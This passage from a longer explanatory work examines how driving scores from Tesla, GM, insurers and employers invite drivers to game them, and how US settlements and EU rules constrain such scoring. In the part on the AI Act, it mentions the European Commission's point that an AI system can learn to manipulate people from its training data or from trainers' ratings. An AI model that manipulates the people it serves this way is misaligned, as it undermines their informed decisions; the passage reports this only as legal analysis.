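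*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in how researchers treat people's responses to being scored. Early work, such as a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and others, treated every response as gaming and looked for models that could withstand it. Later work allowed for people who really improve, such as a student who studies for an exam. A designer who wants drivers to improve can't simply make the score impossible to change, because that would also remove the reason to drive better.

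### Where a driver puts her effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a score can get people to improve. In their model, the person doing the scoring can't see what people do, only some measurements that their actions affect. People have limited effort to spend, and they spend it on whatever raises the score fastest. If actions cost different amounts of trouble, we can write the return on an action as

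return = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / c

Here a₁ is how much the action improves the first measurement, w₁ is how many points each unit of that improvement adds to the score, and c is what the person gives up to take the action. She picks the action with the highest return.

Suppose our driver will put up with $3 worth of trouble a week for the sake of her score (all numbers here are invented). Keeping a longer gap uses up the whole $3, because she arrives later and other cars cut in. It prevents two hard brakes a week in traffic and cuts the share of time she spends too close to the car in front by 10 percentage points. Driving through an amber light instead of braking is only $1 worth of trouble, from worry about a ticket or a crash, and it avoids one hard brake. She meets three such lights a week.

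| How the score works | Longer gap, points per $1 | Amber lights, points per $1 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points per hard brake | 2 | 3 | Runs the lights |
| 6 points per hard brake | 4 | 6 | Runs the lights |
| 3 points per hard brake, plus 0.5 for each percentage point of close following | 3.7 | 3 | Keeps the gap |
| 3 points per hard brake, except at amber lights | 2 | 0 | Keeps the gap |

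Doubling the weight on hard braking or doubling the discount wouldn't change her choice, because either would double the reward for both actions. Giving weight to following distance would reverse it, because leaving a longer gap improves following distance and running lights doesn't. Any weight above 0.3 points per percentage point is enough.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in general that no sensible scoring rule will get a person to choose the action you want if she can replace it with others, do at least as well on every measurement, and have effort left over. When the score counts only hard braking, our driver can make such a swap, because she can avoid two hard brakes by running two lights for $2 instead of keeping a gap for $3. They also show that if no such swap exists, a simple weighted sum of the measurements will work.

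One of their examples is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Matching an hour of study therefore takes forty minutes of cheating plus forty minutes of copying, so a teacher can make studying the best choice. In the simplest version, the teacher can do this by counting the test and homework equally, so that an hour of study raises the grade by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5. If the test counts for 90%, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 2.7 points and becomes the best choice.

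The model assumes that people optimise and that the designer knows how each action affects each measurement. Few drivers would do the calculation, but a driver who sees her score after every trip could easily discover by accident that running the light improves it.

Tesla's published formula gives following distance very little weight. A driver who cuts her unsafe following by 10 percentage points lowers her predicted collisions by about 2%. Cutting her hard braking by less than a tenth of a percentage point would have the same effect. That weight may be right for predicting crashes, since people who follow too closely also brake hard, and the braking measure may already capture much of the danger. But a driver who reads the formula as advice will conclude that following distance hardly matters.

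### What Tesla owners have reported

The best-known stories of gaming come from the launch of Tesla's score in 2021. Owners then needed a score close to 100 to get early access to a test version of the company's driver-assistance software. The formula was public, so they could see exactly what counted.

Vice reports that one driver credited his rising score partly to not stopping for a cyclist who had run a red light, and that he also took extra laps of the block on his way home. Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills* quotes an owner who credited their score to "running yellow lights" and "rolling through stop signs", though the outlet hadn't confirmed the claim. In October 2021, CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* repeated a second-hand story of someone who ran a stop sign to avoid braking. According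 to InsideEVs, another owner filmed a drive in which he lost no points for speeding and ignoring red lights but did lose points for braking, turning and following other cars.

An owner who drove well could still lose points. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive*, a Tesla owner recounts stopping quickly when a light turned yellow at the worst moment, and scoring 97 that day instead of 100.

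Some of the gaming was harmless. The original score measured hard braking as a share of all but the gentlest braking, and later versions kept this. So an owner on a forum thread titled *the unsafe braking score I receive for actually stopping for yellow lights* suggested making up for a hard stop by going for another drive. Suppose someone brakes for 100 seconds in a day, 2 of them hard. Another drive with 100 seconds of moderate braking would cut her share of hard braking from 2% to 1%. With everything else perfect, the current formula would raise her score for the day from 89 to 95 if it still measures braking this way. By Tesla's prediction, five extra miles would add only about one chance in 400,000 of a collision, so the extra drive mostly wastes time and electricity.

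InsideEVs' *It's Not Just You* describes owners who avoided certain roads, chose routes with fewer traffic lights or kept spreadsheets of their scores. Choosing a quieter route is hard to classify as gaming or improvement, because a route with fewer places to crash makes a driver safer without making her drive any better.

This evidence is anecdotal, so it shows that some drivers say they gamed the score, but not how many did or whether anyone crashed because of it. People who post about their scores online are probably keener than most, and some may be joking. The owner who said he ran yellow lights later posted a score of 99 with the caption "After driving like grandma all weekend", which sounds as if his driving had improved. The CleanTechnica writer who repeated the stop-sign story thought that the score had made people drive more safely overall.

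Jin and Vasserman found that claims fell 23% while drivers were being monitored, which is rough evidence that any harmful gaming in that programme was smaller than the real improvement. But those customers didn't know the scoring formula, whereas Tesla's owners did, and many of them badly wanted a near-perfect score.

*Tesla's Safety Score 2.0 Updates Make System More Fair For Insurance* (Loveday, 2023) reports that from March 2023 Tesla's score ignored hard braking when the car detected a yellow light, and that this change might discourage people from "flooring it". Drive Tesla Canada describes the old rule's effect on driving at yellow lights as a common criticism. The exemption works like the last row of the table above. It depends on the hardware. Tesla warns that the cameras can miss a light in bad weather or in the dark, and a phone in a cup holder can't detect lights at all.

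A driver who doesn't brake for a cyclist is responsible for what happens, but a company shares that responsibility if it has been told that its score rewards such behaviour and doesn't change it. Owners could point out the flaw because the formula was public. A secret score with the same flaw would have rewarded running the light just as much.

### A scoring rule that resists gaming

Researchers have measured gaming in other fields. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), which uses "manipulation" to mean gaming, cites a study from Indonesia. After a census there began to ask about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning them by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the rule for benefit eligibility, gaming amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

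A company can try to keep its rule secret and refit it whenever people adapt. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated this, a company that refitted on all its past data went through more than a thousand rules before it came close to a stable one. A company that used only the latest data kept switching between two kinds of rule. They chose the simulation to show how refitting can fail, so refitting may work better in other settings.

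One method measures beforehand how easily people can change each behaviour, then gives less weight to the easy ones. Researchers tested it on 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders already use phone records to score borrowers. An app recorded how people used their phones and, in some weeks, paid them to change a single habit, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent. Their responses showed that outgoing texts were about 17 times easier to change than outgoing calls. To test the method, the app then offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it judged from their phone use that they had a high income, and made similar offers for intelligence and for how active they were on the phone.

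An ordinary statistical rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts, since high earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The gaming-resistant rule reduced the penalty for each text from 0.4 cents to 0.1 cents. Some people saw the rule for their offer and others saw only the offer. This is how far the payments typically were from what people should have received, across all three kinds of offer:

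| | Ordinary rule | Gaming-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| People didn't know the rule | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| People knew the rule | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule made its errors 23% larger. When people knew the rules, the rule designed to resist gaming did 13% better than the ordinary one, and only 8% worse than the ordinary rule did when it was secret. So an insurer that says disclosure would ruin its score may be assuming that it would keep using a score designed to be secret.

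Although the experiment was a hard test of disclosure, it was a weak test of scoring. The average payment was about $3, less than the typical error, and phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income. Each rule used at most three behaviours. The 13% figure is uncertain because it rests on about 250 weekly results for the disclosed ordinary rule and 216 for the resistant rule.

There is a bigger obstacle to using the method for driving. Making more phone calls doesn't make anyone richer, so every response in Kenya was gaming, but driving habits do affect the risk of a crash. Björkegren and colleagues say their model doesn't cover behaviour that causes the outcome. A rule that gives less weight to whatever people change easily would give less weight to the habits drivers could most easily improve, and more to things like working night shifts. That might sort drivers into accurate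 price groups, but it would do little to make them safer, and the nurse from the first section would pay more.

Gaming also favours people who are good at it. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour for the score as people at the 10th. A driver who games an insurer's score gets part of her discount for the same kind of skill.

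### Pretending to need a bigger discount

Personalised discounts give drivers another reason to game the score. If an insurer gives the largest discounts to the drivers who need the most persuading, others may want to look like them. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models a similar problem in travel, where an authority pays people to choose greener transport and pays more to those who are harder to persuade. A keen cyclist gets nothing because she would cycle anyway, so she might pretend to prefer her car.

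Earlier models assumed that the authority would believe whatever type people claimed to be, which makes pretending free. In this one, the authority works out each person's type from her past choices, so the cyclist has to keep driving when she would rather cycle. Her advantage is the extra payment she wins minus the cost of acting out of character. Araldo and colleagues prove a limit on the gain in round t:

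gain ≤ R × √((t − 1) × D / 2)

R is the difference between what the highest and lowest payments are worth to her while she pretends, and D measures how different the two types' choices look to the authority. In the first round the limit is zero, because the authority hasn't seen her do anything yet. The limit is also low if D is small, because pretending then can't change the authority's guess much. Being bad at telling people apart therefore partly protects the authority, but it also leads it to misjudge some honest people.

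A simulation based on real travel choices in London included three types of traveller, who leaned towards cycling, public transport and the car. The payments were nothing, £0.10 and £0.90. Pretending to be a different type left the cyclist worse off overall, but she gained from it when the authority simply believed her.

The result comes from a model and a simulation, with no field data. It covers only one person who picks one false type and keeps it, which excludes more complex strategies such as switching back after winning the higher payment. The limit on the gain from pretending also grows with every round, so the guarantee against pretending eventually fails.

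The cyclist example may carry over badly to driving. The cyclist loses by pretending because she likes cycling, but a driver who finds careful driving a chore saves effort by driving carelessly until the insurer sets her discount. Only drivers who prefer to be careful would lose by pretending. The Australian trial with young drivers sets targets that tighten as a driver improves, so someone could drive badly for a month to get an easier target for the next. This kind of gaming is harmful because drivers can only look dangerous by driving dangerously.

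### Secrecy and consent

If people game what they understand, an insurer has a reason to tell them as little as possible. Secrecy seemed to prevent gaming in Kenya, where people who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though the changes were too noisy to be sure of. But secrecy also keeps people from learning how to improve their score. They can't give informed consent to it either, so the economists' defence of the open-discount programme fails for a secret score.

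Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy gives insiders an advantage over everyone else and tends not to last, because people learn the rule by watching the decisions. A driver who gets a score after every trip can learn a lot about the rule in a month.

How serious the conflict is depends on what the insurer hides. To use the amber-light trick, a driver only needs to know that hard braking counts, which is about the least she must know to consent. If the insurer tells her this but hides the thresholds and weights, she still has a reason to run the light. Hiding them only prevents finer tricks, such as driving 9 mph over the limit when the app counts speeding from 10, or diluting a hard brake with gentle ones. So hiding the details mostly protects the insurer's prices and does little to protect cyclists at the junction.

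Vague rules also misdirect effort. Efthymiou and colleagues show that people who are unsure of a rule favour the measurements they expect to matter most and feel surest about, which may not be the ones the designer cares about. A driver who knows that the app counts braking, but has only heard that it might count following distance, will work on her braking.

The Pennsylvania trial gave drivers rough targets but not the formula. That seems enough for someone deciding whether to try for $100. A delivery driver who has lost her shifts needs more detail, because she can't challenge the decision without knowing which stop or which minute caused it.

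### Scoring causes instead of signs

If the score counted only what causes crashes, drivers could raise it only by driving more safely, so the insurer could publish exactly how it works. Hard braking, by contrast, is mostly a sign of other dangers, though Ebert and colleagues note that it can also cause a crash when the car behind has no time to stop.

Handheld phone use comes closest to this, and the phone can detect it fairly directly. A driver could still use a second phone that the app doesn't know about, but most people wouldn't bother. An insurer risks little by publishing exactly how it counts phone use.

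Following too closely also causes crashes, but drivers can still game a score based on it if it is measured badly. In the versions Tesla explains in detail, unsafe following is the time a driver spends less than one second behind another car, as a share of the time she spends less than three seconds behind, at 50 mph or more. A driver who tailgates for one of the four minutes she spends within three seconds of another car scores 25%. If she then sits two and a half seconds behind a lorry for six minutes, her score falls to 10%, though she has tailgated for just as long. Counting minutes of tailgating per hour of driving would remove that trick. But a phone can't measure the gap, so a score like this requires cameras on the car, and drivers who dislike being watched would have to accept more monitoring to get a fairer score.

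It is also hard to know which habits cause crashes. Efthymiou and colleagues cite a result by John Miller and others that designing a rule that rewards improvement instead of gaming is as hard as working out the causal links between the things it measures. Billions of miles of driving records show which habits go with crashes, but not directly what would happen if drivers changed one habit and kept the rest. An experiment could show that, but it would have to be far larger than any trial described so far, and the insurer would have to repeat it for each habit.

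A factor may be the wrong thing to reward even if it really causes the outcome. Efthymiou and colleagues give the example of heart disease, where both diet and cholesterol matter. A patient can reduce her risk by lowering her cholesterol with drugs, but her doctor may prefer that she eat better. Similarly, driving at 3 a.m. probably causes crashes because people are tired, and Tesla advises owners to plan their trips to avoid the hours between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. A nurse who gives up night shifts to follow that advice isn't gaming the score, because she is safer on the road, but her hospital is left short of a nurse.

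An insurer also loses something by scoring only the causes of crashes. Age and hard braking help it predict claims whether or not they cause crashes, so a rival that keeps using them can pick out the customers who are cheapest to insure. The insurer could base the discount on a published score of causes and secretly use everything else to set the price before the discount. But drivers pay the final price, so they would still have a reason to game the secret part, and they would be agreeing to a deal they only partly understood.

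## Scoring drivers who do not know or cannot refuse

Drivers can game a score, or drive better to raise it, only if they know about it. Many owners of General Motors cars didn't know that insurers could look up how hard they braked. Delivery drivers usually know their scores well, but often the only way to refuse scoring is to give up the job.

### How General Motors enrolled its customers

GM's connected service, OnStar, can call for help after a crash. It used to include Smart Driver, a feature that rated the owner's driving. The *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, describes how buyers ended up with Smart Driver. GM settled the case, so no court has tested the allegations.

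Buyers went through three screens at the dealership. They accepted the terms and privacy statement on the first, where anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that this would switch off "all services", including automatic crash response. The second screen had a single "I accept" button for two unrelated features, Smart Driver and alerts such as low tyre pressure warnings. The third screen's summary of the buyer's choices listed the alerts but not Smart Driver. GM also told dealers to describe Smart Driver as one of the notifications that help owners look after their cars.

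The State of Texas' *Plaintiff's Original Petition*, from a separate suit against GM, adds that the first screen led to 29 pages of terms and 18 pages of privacy policy, and that dealership staff often earned commission for enrolling people. Anderson (2026), in *GM Agrees To $220 Million Settlement After Illegally Selling Your Driving Data*, reports a claim by Washington's attorney general that many drivers were signed up automatically when they subscribed to OnStar.

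GM's second screen listed hard braking, tailgating, late-night driving and location among the things it would record, and warned that a hard brake would count whatever had caused it. But it didn't mention that GM would sell the data. The privacy policy stated that GM did not sell driving data, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). Reading all of this would have given a buyer false reassurance.

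### What drivers saw and what insurers saw

Smart Driver gave its users badges, streaks and feedback on each trip. The Texas petition also mentions a monthly report and a Smart Driver score. GM told users that the feature was "not intended as an assessment of your compliance with driving laws".

Meanwhile, GM was sending the data to Verisk, under a 2016 contract, and to LexisNexis, under a 2019 contract. Both are consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for companies such as insurers. They received drivers' names and vehicle identification numbers, along with records of hard braking, hard acceleration and speeds over 80 mph. Their reports typically covered six months of driving, and LexisNexis listed the date and time of each event.

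According to Texas, GM's contracts required the buyers to turn the data into a driving score, using risk factors that GM had developed, and to license that score to insurers. GM received lump sums and royalties. So drivers had one score they could see, which had no announced effect on their premiums, and another they didn't know about, which did affect their premiums.

GM thus combined a hidden sale with streaks like those in the tuned-message programme. An owner who liked Smart Driver might have worked to protect a streak, thinking that after a bad week she would lose a badge at worst. The FTC stresses this because people have no reason to expect consequences from a feature that looks like a game.

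Many drivers found out when an insurer told them it was refusing or cancelling their cover, or raising the price, because of the report. One told GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

GM also sold location data for uses unrelated to insurance. About nine million vehicles sent their position every three seconds, and GM passed the data to a company that licensed it for planning roads, measuring outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops. The data was precise enough to follow one car as it circled a hospital car park. A driver who didn't mind an insurer counting her hard brakes could still object to being tracked this way.

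### A price without an incentive

If an insurer secretly buys our driver's score and charges her $150 more because it is low, she pays the extra and keeps driving as before.

Secret scoring can therefore sort customers by risk, but it can't give them a reason to drive better. If Jin and Vasserman's simulation of an open programme is a guide, secret scoring loses nearly two thirds of the benefit.

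The insurer's notice does eventually create an incentive, because once our driver knows why her premium rose, she may start leaving a longer gap. But she has already paid for months of driving when nobody had told her that it affected her premium, and she may not know which of her habits raised it.

California bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians anyway, and investigators found that their premiums hadn't been affected. These drivers lost privacy, while drivers in other states could also lose money.

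GM made about $20 million nationwide from its sales to the two agencies, the California Attorney General reports. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million. If both figures cover the same sales, GM earned roughly $2 per driver, far less than the $93 that Jin and Vasserman think drivers would give up to avoid monitoring. An insurer might save enough on claims to pay drivers that much, but GM couldn't have paid it out of $2. The business was probably worthwhile for GM only because it didn't have to get drivers to agree.

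### What the order requires

GM ended its contracts with Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024, after The New York Times reported on them, and withdrew Smart Driver that June. The FTC made its order final in January 2026, according to Technology Law's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices*. For five years GM may not give consumer reporting agencies data on where or how its customers drive. For twenty years it must get people's express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to the emergency services. GM must also let customers see their data, request its deletion and opt out of the collection of location and driving data.

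The order stops the hidden sale of driving data. In reply to comments on the order, the FTC said that drivers of GM cars can still send their data straight to an insurer, through a phone app or a plug-in device, to earn a discount.

The FTC didn't need to decide whether GM had manipulated anyone, because the law it applied treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Drivers couldn't avoid the sale of their data when they hadn't heard of it. The order doesn't settle how good the new consent will be. Five years from now, GM could show buyers another consent screen at a busy dealership, and many might click through it.

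A later settlement deals with part of that problem. On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to end claims by 36 attorneys general. GM must also oversee and train dealerships so that they don't enrol people improperly, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*. The payment is eleven times what GM made from selling the data, or about $21 for each driver whose data it sold. But the money goes to the states, and the settlement itself doesn't reimburse a driver whose premium rose by $150.

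California had already settled with GM for $12.75 million in May. Drivers are suing too, and in April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ruled that GM, LexisNexis and Verisk must face most of the claims in a proposed class action, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026). No ruling in Texas's own case against GM had been reported by early December.

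### Allstate and other companies' apps

Texas brought a similar case in January 2025 against the insurer Allstate and Arity, a data company that Allstate founded. Unlike GM's customers, who had bought a car from the company, the people in this case may never have dealt with Allstate. According to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025), Texas claims that Arity hid tracking software inside other companies' phone apps and gathered trillions of miles of location data from more than 45 million people. The state also alleges that Allstate used the data to set its own prices and sold it to other insurers.

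Texas also says that Arity paid app developers to include the software, which could record data every 15 seconds, and that Allstate bought data from carmakers including Toyota and Mazda. Allstate denies the allegations, according to Black Belt News Network.

If Texas is right, these scores can also count trips on which the phone's owner was a passenger, because a phone moves in the same way whether its owner is driving or sitting in the back of a taxi. Customers can correct this mistake in an insurer's own app, but they can't correct a trip they don't know their phone recorded, so they might pay more for insurance because a taxi driver braked hard.

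No court has yet ruled on whether the tracking in this case was lawful, because where Texas may bring the case is still in dispute. In April 2025 a judge ruled that Texas courts had no power over Allstate or Arity, because neither has its home there. Texas appealed the ruling on Arity. The appeal judges seemed divided at a May 2026 hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026), and there was no reported decision by early December.

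### Would drivers have agreed?

Some of GM's customers would surely have accepted an honest offer. In a survey published in 2016, the Pew Research Center asked American adults about an insurer's offer of a discount for installing a device that tracked their speed and location, with further discounts for safe driving. Of those surveyed, 37% found the offer acceptable, 45% did not, and most of the rest said it depended.

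The survey is old, it sampled fewer than 500 people, and nobody had real money at stake. People may have become used to tracking since then. Even so, opinion was so divided that GM couldn't assume its customers would have agreed if asked. One customer told the company that if they had known about Smart Driver, they "definitely would not have selected it".

### Amazon's cameras

Some delivery drivers know they are being monitored but can't easily refuse. Small contractors deliver many of Amazon's parcels in the US, and in 2021 Amazon began fitting their vans with cameras that film both the road and the driver. Software checks the footage for events such as tailgating, missed stop signs and glances at a phone, and warns the driver aloud. Vice reported that year that drivers had to sign a form consenting to the collection of biometric data, such as measurements of their faces, or lose their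 jobs. The signed form is therefore weak evidence that a driver who needed the work agreed freely.

Drivers also told Vice that the cameras penalised them when another car cut them off or when they checked a side mirror. These events counted towards scores that affected drivers' bonuses and the contractors' income. Amazon responded that accidents fell by 48% and distracted driving by 45% in a trial covering two million miles.

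That would be a far bigger effect than any insurance programme has shown. A large effect is plausible because an employer can coach drivers and a camera records much more than a phone does. But the figures are Amazon's own, and a company that installs cameras often introduces new training at the same time.

Even rare errors matter when drivers lose work for crossing a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera wrongly flags one delivery in 1,000. A driver who makes 900 deliveries a week then gets 0.9 false events a week on average. If she loses a shift for two events in a week, and the errors fall at random, she will lose a shift in about 23% of weeks without doing anything wrong. If somebody watches each clip and throws out nine in ten of the false events, the figure drops to 0.4%, or about one week in five years.

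Real errors consistently affect some drivers more than others. Cars cut in more often in dense traffic, so a driver with a city-centre route would lose more shifts than one in the suburbs, even if they drove equally well. She would also keep losing them, because her route stays the same from week to week.

### Does scoring at work make roads safer?

In 2017 Bell, Taylor and colleagues published *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers*. Some drivers got only warning lights in the cab, others also got coaching from a supervisor who reviewed videos of their driving with them, and a third group got neither. Compared with the third group, the coached drivers improved, but those with lights alone did not clearly improve. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from a conversation about what went wrong, which a score can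 prompt but can't replace.

Monitoring one risk can also lead drivers to take others. Since late 2017 most American long-haul lorries have had to carry a device that records driving hours, so that tired drivers can't falsify their logs. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that drivers kept to the legal hours more often, but crashes didn't measurably fall, and inspectors caught drivers at small firms speeding and driving unsafely more often than before.

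Kleinberg and Raghavan's model explains this well. Many lorry drivers earn by the mile, so a strict limit on hours costs them money unless they go faster. The device measured hours but not speed, and some drivers seem to have responded by driving faster. A firm could add speed to the score, but it could also pay drivers for time spent waiting to load, which would give them less reason to hurry.

### Uber's nudges

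Ride-hailing companies score drivers using passengers' ratings and phone sensors, and a driver whose rating falls too low can lose access to the app. In 2017 The New York Times reported that when drivers tried to stop work, Uber reminded them of earnings goals it had picked for them, which might be only $10 away.

Its rival Lyft tested something very close to the tuned-message programme. To get new drivers to work at busier times, Lyft showed some of them what they could gain by moving from a quiet time to a busy one, and others what they were losing by not moving. The loss message worked better, but Lyft decided not to use it. The company evidently thought the message would exploit drivers rather than inform them, and gave up some extra hours of driving to avoid that.

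These messages weren't meant to improve safety and may have reduced it, because a driver who stays out for another $10 is more tired. From 2018 Uber made its American drivers take six hours off after twelve hours of driving. A fixed limit like this protects a driver from the app's prompts to keep driving and from her own wish to earn more.

### The right to an explanation

Drivers who lose work because of software often struggle to find out why. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that several drivers were entitled to an explanation after Uber's systems flagged them for fraud and Uber closed their accounts. The court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

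The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, turns this sort of protection into general rules for companies that organise work through an app, covering the self-employed as well as employees. A company must tell people in writing, by their first working day, which of their actions it monitors. It must also state the main factors in its automated decisions and how much each one counts. It may not collect data while they are off work, or process data on their emotional state.

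Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a person's account. The company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and the person can ask for a review and expect an answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the person's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. Companies also must not use automated monitoring in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

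In the work-score programme, a courier would at least learn that hard braking counts and how heavily. She could explain that she had stopped for a pedestrian, and somebody would have to consider her explanation. A score that pushes her to run amber lights would be hard to reconcile with the rule on undue pressure. But two weeks is a long time to wait without shifts. The directive also lets the company set the threshold wherever it likes, as long as a person makes the final decision. A haulage firm that scores its own staff would usually fall outside these rules altogether.

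Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a courier generally can't rely on the directive itself in a case against a private company.

### The employers' case

Employers have a better argument for compulsory scoring than insurers do. In US crashes involving large lorries, roughly four in five of the people killed are outside the lorry, and they never agreed to share the road with a tired or distracted professional. A driver's wish not to be watched matters, but it is hard to see why it should matter more than a cyclist's life. A delivery firm also chooses who drives its vans and is responsible for what they do. If it could detect that a driver keeps reading messages at 40 mph and chose not to look, a victim's family would have good reason to blame it.

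This argument doesn't depend on the driver's consent, so it is just as strong if she can't easily find other work. We accept compulsory eye tests for lorry drivers for the same reason.

The cyclist's claim justifies the score only if the score prevents crashes, and does so better than gentler methods. Airlines monitor their flights in great detail to find and fix dangerous patterns, but many do so under agreements that stop managers from using the data to punish individual pilots. The coaching study also suggests that gentler methods can work, since the drivers who improved were those who talked through their mistakes. So the cyclist's claim supports a camera in the van more clearly than it supports an automatic loss of shifts.

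The employer also controls much of what makes driving dangerous. If a firm gives its drivers more parcels than they can deliver at a safe speed, they will score badly for rushing and the firm will penalise them for it. A firm that says it scores drivers for safety should be willing to review its own schedules when many of them score badly on the same routes.

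## European rules on what a score may be used for

In the European Union, a driver's agreement isn't always enough to make a use of her score legal. Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans two practices relevant to scoring, harmful manipulation and social scoring. Social scoring roughly means rating people on their behaviour or character and then penalising them in an unrelated area of life, or more harshly than their behaviour deserves. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

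Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets them (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. Because the fines are so high, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

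### Four conditions for manipulation

A practice breaks the ban on manipulation only if it meets four conditions at once:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She then decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
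4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The ban would therefore probably not cover the cartoon car in the Pennsylvania trial, whose messages came from a fixed rule, however manipulative the messages were. A system that learns which messages work on each driver would meet the first condition, but it would break the ban only if it also met the other three.

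Such a system could easily use techniques the European Commission considers manipulative, such as tailoring highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. The ban covers influence that people notice but can't resist as well as hidden influence, so here the law is closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues.

The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intends it. The European Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples, or because the techniques earn good ratings from the people who train it. An insurer therefore can't avoid the ban by not checking what its software sends. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate precautions, so an insurer that checks its messages beforehand and misses a bad one probably doesn't violate it.

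A driver can make an informed decision only if she understands her options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may be affecting her. The Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can still mislead, so the red alert with "$150" in huge type could count against an insurer. But the effect has to be substantial, and a streak that makes a driver slightly keener to leave her phone alone probably isn't enough.

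### Significant harm

The ban requires significant harm, so it usually won't apply to the insurer. The European Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it lasts. A driver who puts in $120 worth of effort for a $100 discount because of a streak has lost $20, which is far from significant. In an example from the Commission, the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

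Harm to other people also counts, so a badly chosen streak could break the law. Suppose an insurer shows its million customers a count of their days without a hard brake, and this leads one in 100 of them to run one extra amber light a month. That makes 120,000 extra lights a year. If one in 50,000 of them ends in an injury, the insurer can expect the streak to cause two or three injuries a year, even though any one driver is very unlikely to hurt anybody.

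Even if the insurer's messages prevent more injuries than they cause, they differ from the chatbot in who benefits. The smoker gets the benefit as well as the discomfort, whereas a cyclist hit at a junction gains nothing from gentler driving elsewhere. The Commission also asks whether the company could have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it. Tesla owners described the amber-light problem publicly in 2021, so an insurer could hardly say it had no warning.

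### Where persuasion ends

According to the European Commission, persuasion works openly and gives people relevant, accurate information that they can evaluate for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses.

Consent can make an otherwise manipulative technique legitimate. The Commission says an AI system may use subliminal techniques to teach people a language if it is open about this and they freely agree. A driver who asks her app for a streak because she wants to stop texting at the wheel is in a similar position. Noggle would probably agree, since he counts conditioning that serves a patient's own beliefs as therapy.

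The Commission also suggests that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This test is the weakest part of its account. An insurer and its customers both gain from fewer crashes, so an exaggerated crash warning starts to look like persuasion. Noggle would still call it manipulation, because the insurer is trying to make drivers more frightened than the facts justify. The Commission treats shared interests as only one sign among several, so an authority could reasonably give more weight to whether the warning was accurate.

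### What counts as social scoring

The ban on social scoring applies to AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that either happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

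A driving score easily fits the first part of this definition. The European Commission's examples of social behaviour include whether someone obeys traffic rules, and its examples of personal characteristics include location and movement. So whether a driving score is legal depends on what a company does with it.

The ban can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. It can also apply when a human makes the final decision, if the software's score plays an important enough part. A delivery firm therefore couldn't avoid the ban by having a manager approve every suspension with a click.

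The European Commission doesn't regard passengers' star ratings as social scoring if software merely adds them up. A ride-hailing driver who loses work because of low ratings would therefore have no case under the ban on social scoring, but one who loses work because of a score based on phone sensor data might.

### Speeding and bank statements

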